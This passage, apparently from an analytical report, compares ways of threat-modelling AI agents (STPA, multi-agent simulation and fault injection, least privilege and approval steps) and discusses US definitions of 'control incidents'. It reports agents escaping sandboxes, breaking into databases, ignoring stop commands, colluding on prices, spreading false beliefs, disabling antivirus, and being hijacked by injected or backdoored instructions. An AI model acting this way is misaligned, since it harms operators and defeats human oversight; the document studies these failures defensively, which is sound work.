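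Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causes that traditional hazard analyses found, and many more. But they are promoting their own method, and the handbook gives no figures. The traditional methods they name, such as fault trees, trace failures and deviations, so the claim is weak evidence of how STPA compares with threat catalogues.

None of these comparisons involved AI agents, and neither loss-of-control study ran a threat catalogue alongside STPA. The case for using both therefore rests on comparisons involving ships and cars, and on the fairly obvious point that a list of attacks and an analysis of commands will miss different things.

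### Time, judgement and missing probabilities

STPA can produce an overwhelming amount of material. Carlucci and colleagues modelled only three controllers with seven commands between them, which yielded 22 unsafe control actions and then about 250 scenarios. The scenarios were too detailed to be useful, so the team grouped them into about 30 general ones. They used one instance of a language model to generate the scenarios and another to group them, but don't report how long the analysis took. Leveson and Thomas say STPA takes much less time and money than traditional methods, but again give no figures. For a company with three agents and a handful of commands, the work should be manageable, and it takes the least effort before anyone has built the system.

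Using a language model to speed up the analysis creates new problems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The hazards include unlogged calls to the model, reports released with known errors, and system descriptions tampered with to steer the result. Carlucci and colleagues similarly warn that help from a model can skew which scenarios people consider.

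The results also depend on who does the analysis. Sahay and colleagues' list of 17 unsafe control actions includes "the engine controller was hacked". Leveson and Thomas insist that an unsafe control action should state the context in which a command is harmful and leave its causes to the fourth step, so a stricter analyst would have left that entry out and counted fewer than 17. Thomas (2024) says in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards, but they argue that STPA makes these judgements visible, so that someone else can check them. That argument is reasonable, and STRIDE is no better on this point, since Sahay and colleagues found that it depends on the experience of whoever leads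 the exercise.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, which is a problem for a manager who has 30 scenarios and the budget to deal with five. Leveson and Thomas defend this as deliberate, because STPA is meant to find the worst case. They argue that probabilities make sense for parts that wear out at random, but not for software or people. They also describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A team can still rank its scenarios by the severity of the loss each could lead to. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank theirs, because estimates made from public documents would look more precise than they were. They leave ranking to developers, who have incident records. A company that has only just started to use agents has no such records,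 so it would have to rank by severity and accept that it may spend money on something that never happens.

### Whether anyone can draw the control structure

The remaining objection, and the most serious for AI agents, is that STPA examines only the commands and connections that somebody has put on a diagram. Leveson and Thomas reply that a team can begin with one controller, one command and one process, and fill in the rest as the analysis reveals gaps. They also stress that putting a command on the diagram does not mean assuming it will be obeyed. An arrow from the company to the executor means only that the company can send instructions, and the analysis includes what happens if the executor ignores them.

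These replies work well for a system that is still being designed, but less well for an agent that can invent its own actions. An aircraft's brake controller has a few known commands, so an analyst can go through them all. Carlucci and colleagues had to treat every command their coding agent might run as one control action, because it can run any command on a computer. This action becomes unsafe when the agent "exceed[s] scope of assigned task", which is correct but hardly more specific than saying that the agent might do something it shouldn't. STPA is therefore most useful when the operator has already restricted the agent to a few narrow tools, such as an executor that can only move, copy and delete files.

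Barrett and colleagues raise a more extreme version of the problem. If a very advanced AI system turned out to be uncontrollable, there would be no effective control structure to draw. They suggest that trying to draw one could still be worthwhile, because it might show the designers that they shouldn't build the system. They say it is an open question whether the method can cover such systems.

An agent doesn't have to be that advanced to make the diagram wrong. Before July 2026, a diagram of OpenAI's test would have shown many agents with no connections between them, because OpenAI intended none. It would probably have included the package server they all used. Leveson and Thomas warn about controllers that share a process but cannot communicate, since each may make wrong assumptions about what the others are doing. They worry that such controllers will coordinate too little, whereas OpenAI's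 agents used the server to work together.

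## The fourth view: study the whole group of agents

If a company tested the executors at its two backup sites separately, both would probably pass. In each test, the tester would tell the executor that the other site holds a copy, and the executor would delete a file that really was a duplicate. The data disappears only when both executors run at once.

On the fourth view, a team should therefore test and model the whole group of agents. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has written two reports on how to do this. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that a single organisation controls, and includes the warning that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The sequel, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues,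 2026), also covers agents that belong to different organisations. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources released it as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, object that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They distinguish three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. Because cooperation is sometimes the failure, a test that simply scores an agent for cooperating can't show whether it is safe.

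In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make a similar complaint about security tests. They say AI red teams mostly look for flaws in single models and overlook behaviour that arises when models, users and their surroundings interact.

### Five ways a group can fail

An error can grow as agents pass it on. In an invented case from the 2025 Gradient report, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand for 105,000 units when the chart shows 10,500. The purchasing agent places rush orders, the planning agent moves workers off other products, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states. All three do their jobs competently, but they rely on a figure that a human colleague would probably have questioned.

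Agents can also come to share a wrong belief. This happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet created an empty file named after the list, and every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours on the search, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list.

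False assumptions about what other agents know are harder to spot, because every message may be accurate. Reid and colleagues imagine a power cut in which an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "now stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but still too fragile for a full load. The grid agent assumes that the agent that writes public announcements knows what an engineer means by the word. That agent takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. When they do, the substation fails again.

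Sometimes each agent acts sensibly for its own goal, but the combined result is bad. In another of the report's invented cases, one agent at a retailer must keep products in stock, while another must avoid tying up cash in unsold goods. The first orders more, so the second delays the orders. The first then marks everything as critical, and the second responds by requiring the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000. The first then splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and gets random shortages and surpluses, even though both agents do well by their own measures.

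Finally, agents can collude without being told to. In its summary of the 2026 report, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes two competing sellers' agents. One raises its price by a dollar, and the other matches the rise instead of undercutting it. Each observes that the other follows, so both keep raising prices. They never exchange messages, so a search of message logs would not reveal the collusion. Customers pay more and the sellers profit, so the sellers have little reason to look for it. This differs from the collusion in the threat catalogues, where agents approve one another's bad work.

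These cases don't all support the fourth view equally. The misread chart and the invented list both began with one agent's error, which a good test of that agent might have caught, and the group then made the consequences worse. The two executors, the retailer's agents and the price-matching agents are better evidence that some failures exist only between agents, because nobody can find the mistake by looking at one of them. But most of the cases are illustrations, and the AI Village is the only recorded incident.

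The department also concedes that none of the failures in the report is entirely new. Price-fixing, for example, existed long before AI agents. But the department argues that agents make such failures faster and larger, and leave people fewer chances to step in.

### Long chains and shared blind spots

Two calculations show why a group can be much less reliable than its members. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one task in five has at least one failed step.

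This calculation assumes that later agents never repair earlier errors, and that each step's chance of success doesn't depend on the steps before it. The figure would rise to about 90% if later agents repaired half of all errors, but only to about 83% if they repaired a tenth. The lower repair rate may be more realistic. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic, much like the three agents in the backup example. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

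If the steps tend to fail on the same difficult tasks, the errors fall on fewer tasks and more tasks have none. If each of 20 steps fails on 1% of tasks, the share of tasks without any error could be anywhere from 80%, if no two steps fail on the same task, to 99%, if all 20 always fail together. The calculation also treats all errors alike, so it doesn't measure how much damage an error does as it spreads.

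Shared weaknesses do much more harm when agents check one another. Suppose three verifiers each miss 10% of errors, and any one of them can stop a bad deletion. If they miss errors independently, all three miss the same error 0.1³ of the time, or 0.1%, so 10 out of 10,000 errors get through. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second and third verifiers catch nothing that the first one missed, and 1,000 get through.

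Real verifiers are likely to fall somewhere in between, and even a small overlap can let many more errors through. Suppose three verifiers each miss 10% of errors. If 2% of all errors are of a kind that every verifier misses, and the verifiers miss the rest independently, about 205 errors in 10,000 get past all three, roughly 20 times as many as with full independence. A fourth verifier would barely help, because almost all the remaining errors are of the kind that every verifier misses. Even with full independence, requiring two of the three verifiers to object before anything stops, rather than one, raises the share of missed errors from 0.1% to 2.8%.

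According to Reid and colleagues, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 AI models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If two models chose at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. The 60% only counts questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the chance that a second verifier misses what the first one missed. But it is a good reason not to assume that models' errors are independent, even when the models come from different companies.

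Verifiers that start out independent can also lose their independence by talking to each other. According to the 2026 report, Weng and colleagues found that many leading models tend to conform to what other agents say. One remedy is a blind vote, in which each agent answers before it sees the others' answers. Another is to use different models, although the AI Village had a mix of models and the belief in the list still spread there.

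### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, is the experiment that comes closest to an office full of agents. In February 2026 they set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, a long-term memory and messaging services. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual computer and an email account. The agents talked to people and to one another on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with them and tried to make them fail.

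Most of the 16 published cases are therefore attacks, and they say little about harm that nobody intended. The cases divide roughly as follows:

| How the case arose | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that worked, at least partly | 7 | Agents gave strangers private emails, accepted a false owner, filled up a mail server, made excessive concessions to a researcher who shamed them, followed planted rules and spread a defamatory message |
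| Attack that failed | 4 | Agents refused to pass on malicious instructions, forge an email's sender, alter stored emails or obey an impostor |
| Mixed origin | 2 | An agent disabled its own email program after a stranger pressed it to delete a secret; agents got into long exchanges with each other, first by accident and then in a deliberate test |
| No attack | 3 | The model's provider cut off answers on political topics; one agent taught another to download papers; one agent warned another about a researcher's requests |

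Only the last two rows bear directly on unintended harm, and only some of those cases involve several agents. In the two that involved several agents and no attack, the agents helped each other. Doug, which had learned to download research papers, explained the method to Mira, and they worked out together why it failed on Mira's computer. Later Doug noticed that a researcher had sent both of them the same suspicious request, and persuaded Mira to refuse such requests in future. (Mira announced the new policy, but Shapira and colleagues found no record of it in Mira's memory files.)

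The long exchanges come closest to unintended harm between agents. In the original accident, two agents seemed unable to stop answering each other, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers tried to reproduce the effect by telling two agents to reply to each other's messages. The agents did so for about an hour, then stopped by themselves. In another attempt, a researcher asked one agent to compare notes with another, called Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code in the chat to compare. It recognized the mistake after about six minutes.

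Some of the attacks also exposed weaknesses that don't depend on an attacker. In one, a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly refused to believe it, and one praised their agreement as "good redundancy". But both had checked by asking the Discord account that was supposedly compromised, so if its answer had been false, both would have been wrong. In another attack, a researcher got an agent to adopt rules that the researcher could secretly edit, and the agent then shared the link to those rules with another agent without being asked. Well-meant but faulty rules could spread in the same way.

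Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that these failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice that the program isn't meant for several users at once. The agents rarely acted unless a person prompted them. The study is weaker evidence for the fourth view than its reputation might suggest. It shows that agents influence one another in ways a test of a single agent would miss, but the influence was often beneficial, and most of the damage began with a person.

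### Studies of failed tasks

For ordinary work without attackers, the study most often cited is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues. They examined seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. According to Reid and colleagues, about one failure in three came from miscoordination between agents:

- An agent did something other than what its stated reasoning implied.
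- The group wandered off the task.
- An agent guessed when it should have asked for clarification.
- An agent kept back information that another needed.

Shapira and colleagues add that Cemri's team also found agents going round in circles and using up their computing budget.

One in three is a large share, and a company that tests its agents only one at a time would probably miss many of these failures. The other two thirds have other causes. Even some of the miscoordination might show up in a test of one agent, since an agent can contradict its own reasoning when it runs alone. Whether a failure counts as a fault in one agent or a fault between agents depends partly on who classifies it.

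Barrak's result supports the same conclusion. If a bad first plan is the best predictor of failure, a better planner may do more good than a study of the whole group. Reid and colleagues accept this, and add that more reliable agents pass on fewer errors. But the same result shows that the later agents let most errors through, and a company can learn this only by running the agents together.

### Simulation, deliberate faults and staged deployment

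The main method for studying a group is simulation, which puts real agents in an artificial world so that their mistakes have no consequences outside it. Reid and colleagues recommend using the same models, instructions and tools as in the planned deployment, because even a reworded prompt can change how the group behaves. The team running the simulations repeats each one many times, since the same starting point can lead to different results, and varies one thing at a time, such as the number of agents.

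To detect false assumptions about other agents, the 2025 report suggests asking each agent, before it acts, to predict what the others will do, and then comparing the predictions with what happens. In the two-site example, each executor would predict that the other site will keep its copy. Both predictions would be wrong, and the team would discover the problem before any real data was at risk.

Rare failures can take a long time to turn up, so the team can also cause them on purpose, which is called fault injection. In the case of the misread chart, Reid and colleagues would put the false figure into a simulation and add up what the company would have spent because of it. They would then show the resulting plans to a human manager and time how long the manager takes to trace the problem back to the chart.

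The company with the backups could try faults like these:

| Fault that the team introduces | What it tests | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| The copy at the other site becomes unreadable just before a clean-up | Assumptions about the other executor | The executor deletes its own copy without checking |
| The planner's list of unused files includes a folder in daily use | Whether errors grow | The executor deletes the folder and the verifier approves |
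| One of three verifiers confidently approves a bad deletion | Conformity | The other two change their verdict |
| A file in shared storage falsely says that a trial restore succeeded | Shared wrong beliefs | The agents still rely on the file after an employee has corrected it |

The last test covers how hard it is to correct an agent after it adopts a wrong answer. Reid and colleagues note that current conformity benchmarks measure how easily an agent adopts a wrong answer but leave out correction. In the AI Village, correcting agents took up most of the time.

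Fault injection shows the company what would happen if something went wrong, but not how often it will go wrong. The team also has to think of the fault first, and threat catalogues have the same limitation.

The Gradient Institute's other main recommendation is to deploy in stages, so that early mistakes are cheap and reversible. For the backups, there would be four:

1. *Simple simulations.* The agents get a small set of dummy files and a savings target.
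2. *A realistic sandbox.* They work on an isolated replica of the company's storage.
3. *A pilot.* They handle one department's real files while employees watch closely.
4. *Full deployment with monitoring.* They handle everything, and the company looks out for both known and new kinds of failure.

A pilot is more realistic than a simulation, but Reid and colleagues point out that close supervision can hide coordination problems, which appear when the supervisors leave. A pilot may also be too small. If the company tried its agents at only one site, it would not see the failure that requires two sites.

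### Do small simulations predict real deployments?

Hammond and colleagues called in 2025 for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. The 2025 Gradient report gives several reasons to doubt that they match. Simulations usually offer fewer tools, run for less time and present tidier information than real work does. A detailed simulation can look convincing and still not match the company it is meant to represent.

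The incidents of 2026 suggest that these doubts are justified. For example, a small trial would probably have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents built. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. Three agents form three pairs, but 1,200 agents form 719,400.

A failure rate measured in one set-up may also be far too high for another, even with the same models. OpenAI found this when it repeated its hacking tests with the harness and instructions of its commercial product.

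To allow for such differences, Reid and colleagues propose a safety factor, as engineers use for bridges. If a failure occurs in a proportion p of simulations, the team multiplies p by a factor n, which should be larger the less the team trusts the simulation. With a 2% failure rate and a factor of five, it would plan for a 10% failure rate. The idea is sensible, but the choice of n is a matter of judgement, and the formula adds no margin where a company most needs one. If the simulations produce no failures, p is zero, so the estimate is zero whatever the value of n.

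To avoid overstating safety, the company could use the highest failure rate that its results don't rule out, instead of zero. After 300 simulations without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the rate in the simulation is below about 1%, and multiplying by a factor of five would give 5%. But no factor can correct for a cause that the simulation leaves out. If the simulated agents have no shared server, p doesn't include the risk that real agents will use one to organise themselves, however many times the team runs the simulation.

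A failure that does occur in a simulation is more useful, even if its frequency means little. If one simulated executor deletes its copy because it trusts the other site, the company knows that its design allows this and can change the design without estimating how likely the failure is. Such a fix is usually easy to make before deployment.

The company can also test its simulations against its own experience. Reid and colleagues recommend using each stage to check the findings of the one before, and investigating any discrepancy before moving on. Suppose the team plants bad deletions in both the sandbox and the pilot, with spare copies ready in the pilot, and the verifier rejects nine out of ten in the sandbox but only five out of ten in the pilot. The sandbox was then a poor guide to at least this part of the job, and the company should find out why before it connects a second site.

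## The fifth view: ordinary security engineering is enough

Before paying to simulate two sites, the company might ask why its executors can delete backups at all. For decades, engineers have limited what users and programs can access or change. People who hold the fifth view think the same limits will stop most of the harm agents do, and that a new kind of threat model would distract from applying them.

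Bernard Montel, a field technology chief at the security company Tenable, argues this in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame*. He says that an agent behaving unpredictably is almost always doing what it was optimised to do, in a way its developers failed to anticipate. In The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, Karthik Vaidhyanathan, who researches software engineering in Hyderabad, gives an example very close to the deleted backups. He imagines an agent that has to cut a company's computing costs and shuts down some of the company's systems because nobody had properly restricted its permissions.

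The view also has official support. In joint guidance on agentic AI, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK say AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". They advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Rocky Giglio, who runs the service provider Cloud Security Pros, as saying the answer is "almost too simple, which is good security practice". He added that agents do need some new controls.

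### The argument against the word "rogue"

Montel objects to the word "rogue" because it gives companies a scapegoat and draws their attention away from strict permissions to "sci-fi debates about moral alignment". *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the case of OpenAI's agents that got into Australian and US government databases. OpenAI had not predicted this, but as far as Higgins can tell, it had not restricted the agents to prevent it either.

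The word "rogue" is also ambiguous. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use "rogue agents" mainly for agents that an attacker has compromised, whereas a commentary in Fortune (2026) uses "rogue AI" for agents that act against their users' wishes. In one of its examples, Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to ensure that agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk and ignore her repeated commands to stop.

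Yue's experience is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Rogue AI isn’t rebellion. It’s obedience* (Trent, 2026) that an agent does exactly what someone told it to do or allowed it to do. Yue had told her agent to stop, and Jason Lemkin had told Replit's agent to change nothing, so only "allowed" can cover these cases. But if "allowed" means anything the access settings fail to prevent, every harmful act by an agent was allowed and no case could disprove the claim. It seems better to drop "rogue", which suggests a motive nobody needs to assume, without replacing it with "obedient", so that we can still say an agent did something its operator had forbidden.

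### Limits set before an agent runs

*Least privilege* is the starting point. Montel would give agents read-only access by default, and the agencies would limit each one to the exact resources, operations and period its job requires. The executor might get permission to delete from two folders of temporary files but not from the backups. The backups would then survive no matter how the executor interpreted its task. But somebody has to sort the storage first, and the executor can save money only in places that person thought of. If the two folders account for 8% of the bill, the company won't get its 20% saving.

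OWASP introduced a newer principle, *least agency*, with its agentic Top 10. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) defines it as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. It limits how much an agent decides for itself, whereas least privilege limits what the agent can access. The company might let the agents report which files cost the most and leave the deleting to a fixed rule that clears temporary files after 90 days. A badly written rule could still destroy the backups, but that would be an ordinary fault, which testers know how to find. However, the company would lose much of what it wanted from the agents, since it presumably chose them to act on savings that nobody had written a rule for.

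*Separate, short-lived credentials* would have helped the backups least. According to TechRepublic, many agents inherit the login of a person or another system, which makes it hard to tell who did what. The agencies recommend a distinct cryptographic identity for each agent and credentials that expire when the job is done. In IT Brew's *Should IT pros worry about rogue AI agents?*, Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity-verification company Trua, also suggests tokens that link an agent's actions to an employee. But a credential that lasts an hour still gives the executor plenty of time to delete an archive. The company would at least know at once which agent had done it, and no agent could reuse permissions left over from an earlier job. The drawbacks are modest, since the change takes some engineering work and a job will occasionally stop halfway because its credential has expired.

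*Approval for irreversible actions* would probably have saved the backups, because few people would approve deleting all of them. The agencies want a human checkpoint before an agent deletes critical records, and they say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. But approvals take people's time. If the executor asked about each of 10,000 files and each request took 30 seconds, the reviewer would need about 83 hours and probably wouldn't be reading carefully by the end.

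Montel would match oversight to risk. Low-risk tasks run unattended, medium-risk tasks get a periodic check afterwards, and high-risk actions need approval first. He would also audit a random sample of routine tasks. This works well for small, frequent errors. But if the company audits 5% of its clean-ups, it has a 95% chance of missing the single disastrous one, and the audit would come too late to prevent the damage anyway. Montel also wants approval requests to be short, plain summaries. For deletions, the storage system should produce the summary, perhaps as a list of folders with their sizes and purposes, so that the reviewer doesn't depend on the executor's description.

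*Separation of duties* means that no person or program can complete a sensitive action alone. The agencies suggest distinct roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with several agents approving moderate-stakes actions and a human also approving high-stakes ones. The company's verifier did not provide this safeguard, because it checked only after the executor had deleted the files. A useful separation would remove the executor's right to delete. The executor would instead submit a list to a separate service, which would delete only files that the company could still restore from another copy. Clean-ups would take longer, and the company would have to build and maintain another component.

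Together, these measures would almost certainly have prevented the loss. But the agencies also say organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Permanently deleting a company's files is not low-risk, so an operator that followed this advice strictly would have cancelled the project, which would also have saved the backups. The agencies accept that kind of sacrifice and put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency, but a company that has already paid for its agents may not.

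### How much misconfiguration explains

Many of the disclosed incidents involved misconfiguration, as we would expect on this view. Anthropic's open internet connection is one example, and another is the case in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies. *The Tireless Threat* reports that the evaluators had given a fictional target a domain name that matched a real company's, and that a misconfiguration had left the test connected to the internet. Axios describes a smaller case in which a misconfigured firewall let an agent scan systems outside its own network.

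Security practitioners tend to find all this familiar. One told Axios that the big laboratories' "fear-mongering" was causing a "collective eye roll". At the security startup Armadin, an agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, reasoning that the flag might be on the system behind it. Evan Peña, a co-founder, says his team had to learn to add guardrails, context and rules of engagement. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Aviv Nahum of Above Security blames the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents on "preventable security mistakes".

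Evidence from ordinary businesses is harder to interpret. *The Tireless Threat* cites an IBM report in which 92% of organisations that had an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls, but that figure doesn't show how many organisations without a breach lacked them too. The report also found that 43% of the AI-related breaches involved "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without approval, so many of the breaches may have had little to do with an agent's choices. Nobody has properly measured what better controls achieve, either. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford laboratory on trustworthy AI, says in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) that no large long-term studies compare incident rates between organisations with detailed technical frameworks for agents and those with broader governance.

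"Ordinary" security is also less common than the name suggests. Kristin Lowery of the security company Optiv told Alspach that many organisations have no reliable inventory of where their agents operate, which identities they use and what data they can reach. Only 21% of executives in a briefing covered by Help Net Security reported complete visibility into agents' permissions, tool use and data access. Most of the people making this argument sell the missing controls. Still, a company can't restrict an agent it doesn't know it has, which is a good reason to start with the basics.

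### Three kinds of harm that the usual limits can miss

Least privilege leaves an agent with whatever access its task requires, and that can be enough to do harm. The agencies give the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. Such an agent might well need control over updates, so reviewers checking its permissions would find nothing excessive. An approval step would help only if somebody had already classed disabling updates as high-risk.

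A team that considers only attackers will choose its permissions and approval steps to guard only against them, which is a problem for the claim that nobody needs a new threat model.

Agents can also find gaps that their operator doesn't know about, as OpenAI's did. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* notes that the model apparently recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle. But a threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout says in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that unknown gaps are a decades-old problem, since an overlooked network connection can always defeat a firewall rule. Engineers already use several overlapping controls because they expect some to fail.

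That is a fair reply, but most programs in a sandbox don't search for a way out. *The Tireless Threat* adds that rate limits and session timeouts assume an attacker who will give up when the effort exceeds the likely reward. This is a little overstated, because intruders have long used scripts that don't get tired. But a password-guessing script only guesses passwords, whereas an agent that fails at guessing may look for a password in a public code repository. The old controls are still useful, but engineers now need to test them against persistent software that is already inside the system.

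The last problem is that permissions that are harmless separately can cause harm in combination. Snyk's *How AI Agents Still Break Security When Nothing Is Broken* argues that many serious failures appear only when one agent's output becomes another's input, even though each agent has suitably narrow permissions. Snyk sells a threat-modelling product, and both of its recent examples involve untrusted or malicious input, but the same kind of failure can happen by accident. Suppose one agent may read customers' files to find duplicates, and another may email a weekly cost report to an outside consultant. The first lists the largest duplicates by file name, and the second pastes the list into its report. Some file names include customers' names, so the consultant receives those too.

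A review that checks each permission separately would approve both agents. Checking combinations is much more work, because 20 permissions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Snyk proposes separating capabilities so that no workflow can both read sensitive data and send messages outside. This is a familiar security principle, but the company has to examine the whole workflow to apply it and may have to give up the automatic report.

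### The same controls with a different explanation

The five views overlap a great deal on what a company should do. A holding area for deleted files, a second approval for bulk deletions and a storage system that protects the last restorable copy all came from the first three views, and all are ordinary permissions and approval steps. The agencies want AI security to stay within cyber security, but they don't claim that existing practice is already adequate. Their guidance recommends OWASP's lists, MITRE's ATLAS, STPA and tests with several agents, and it describes analysis of single components as insufficient. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, uses different wording and calls advanced agents "a qualitative shift in how software operates", but the two descriptions are compatible in practice.

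The remaining disagreement is about why agents cause harm. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* distinguishes research on alignment (whether a system reliably pursues the objectives its developers intended) from research on external control and security. Montel focuses almost entirely on the second. But permissions alone can't explain why only two of the seven models in AISI's tests took unsanctioned actions.

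Montel could answer that developers optimised those two models differently. That may well be true, but then part of the fault lies in the training, which is the subject of the alignment debates he calls a distraction.

Whichever explanation is right, the company should restrict the executor's access, because it can do that the same day and can't retrain the model. The explanation matters more for the next job. If the only fault was that the executor could reach the backups, the company can correct that setting and reuse the agent elsewhere. If the model tends to take any available route to its target, that tendency will carry over to the next task, where the company may not yet know which files need protecting.

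## Can an uninstructed action be told apart from an attack?

Suppose the company's storage log shows that the executor deleted the backups with its own credentials. The log would look the same whether the executor acted without any instruction, followed an instruction that an outsider had hidden in a file, or ran on a model that someone had tampered with before the company started using it.

The five views disagree about how much this distinction matters. On the hazard view, the question can wait, because a storage system that protects the last restorable copy will block its deletion no matter who wanted the deletion. A threat catalogue lists different controls under each entry, so it helps only if someone can work out which entry applies. The US government has now sided with those who think the distinction matters, by giving uninstructed actions their own category.

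### The definitions of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the US government's current name for AI. A recent executive order tells federal agencies to use the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The document's ten practices are voluntary and range from preparation to reporting.

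The central term is "SI control incident". As a legal commentary in the National Law Review sets out, an event has to meet several conditions to count as one:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- The actions are uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take them.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed, whether explicit or implicit.
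- The operator imposed those limits to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the executor tried to delete the backups and the storage system blocked the attempt, that would probably be a near-miss.

The conditions do not include harm. The agent that pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code in AISI's tests would almost certainly meet them, although AISI found no real-world harm. An agent that does enormous damage without breaching any limit would not meet them.

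The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents as US law defines them, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without authority, contacts outsiders or makes payments nobody approved.

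### Four cases under the definition

| Case | Who directed the deletion | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The executor deletes the backups to save 20% | Nobody | Probably, if keeping data recoverable was an implicit policy |
| A planted file tells the executor to delete them | The outsider who planted it | No |
| Someone has trained the model to delete backups when it reads a certain phrase | Whoever built in that behaviour | No |
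| The operator says to finish "whatever it takes", and the executor deletes the backups | Unclear, since the operator demanded a result and never mentioned backups | Uncertain, but probably |

The agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, but an adversary may direct only part of what happens. In Irregular's backup experiment, the malicious user directed the download of malware but not the agent's decision to switch off the antivirus program. The definition is about actions, so it seems best to classify the two separately. A single run can then contain both an attack and an uninstructed action.

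The backdoored model is much harder to recognise. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that stays inactive until something triggers it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The agencies exclude models that someone has backdoored intentionally. But training can also produce bad habits by accident, as it did when OpenAI's training rewarded agents for getting round obstacles. Both tendencies are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and an operator who sees only the agent's actions may be unable to tell them apart. The best evidence is in the training data, which the developer has but the operator usually doesn't.

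"Whatever it takes" is more sensibly read as a general demand for success than as an instruction to take any particular action. A manager who tells an employee to close a deal whatever it takes has not asked for a burglary. Taken literally, the phrase would authorise every means, and any accident that followed a pushy prompt would count as an instructed act. Irregular's lead agent, whose prompt told it not to take no for an answer, could then never have a control incident. The wording of the prompt still matters as a cause, however the company classifies the result.

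### How far implicit policies reach

No operator can list everything an agent must not do, so the definition needs the phrase "explicit or implicit policies", but the phrase also makes it vague. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a May 2026 case very close to the running example. An agent at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent could get past the guardrails because it had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone.

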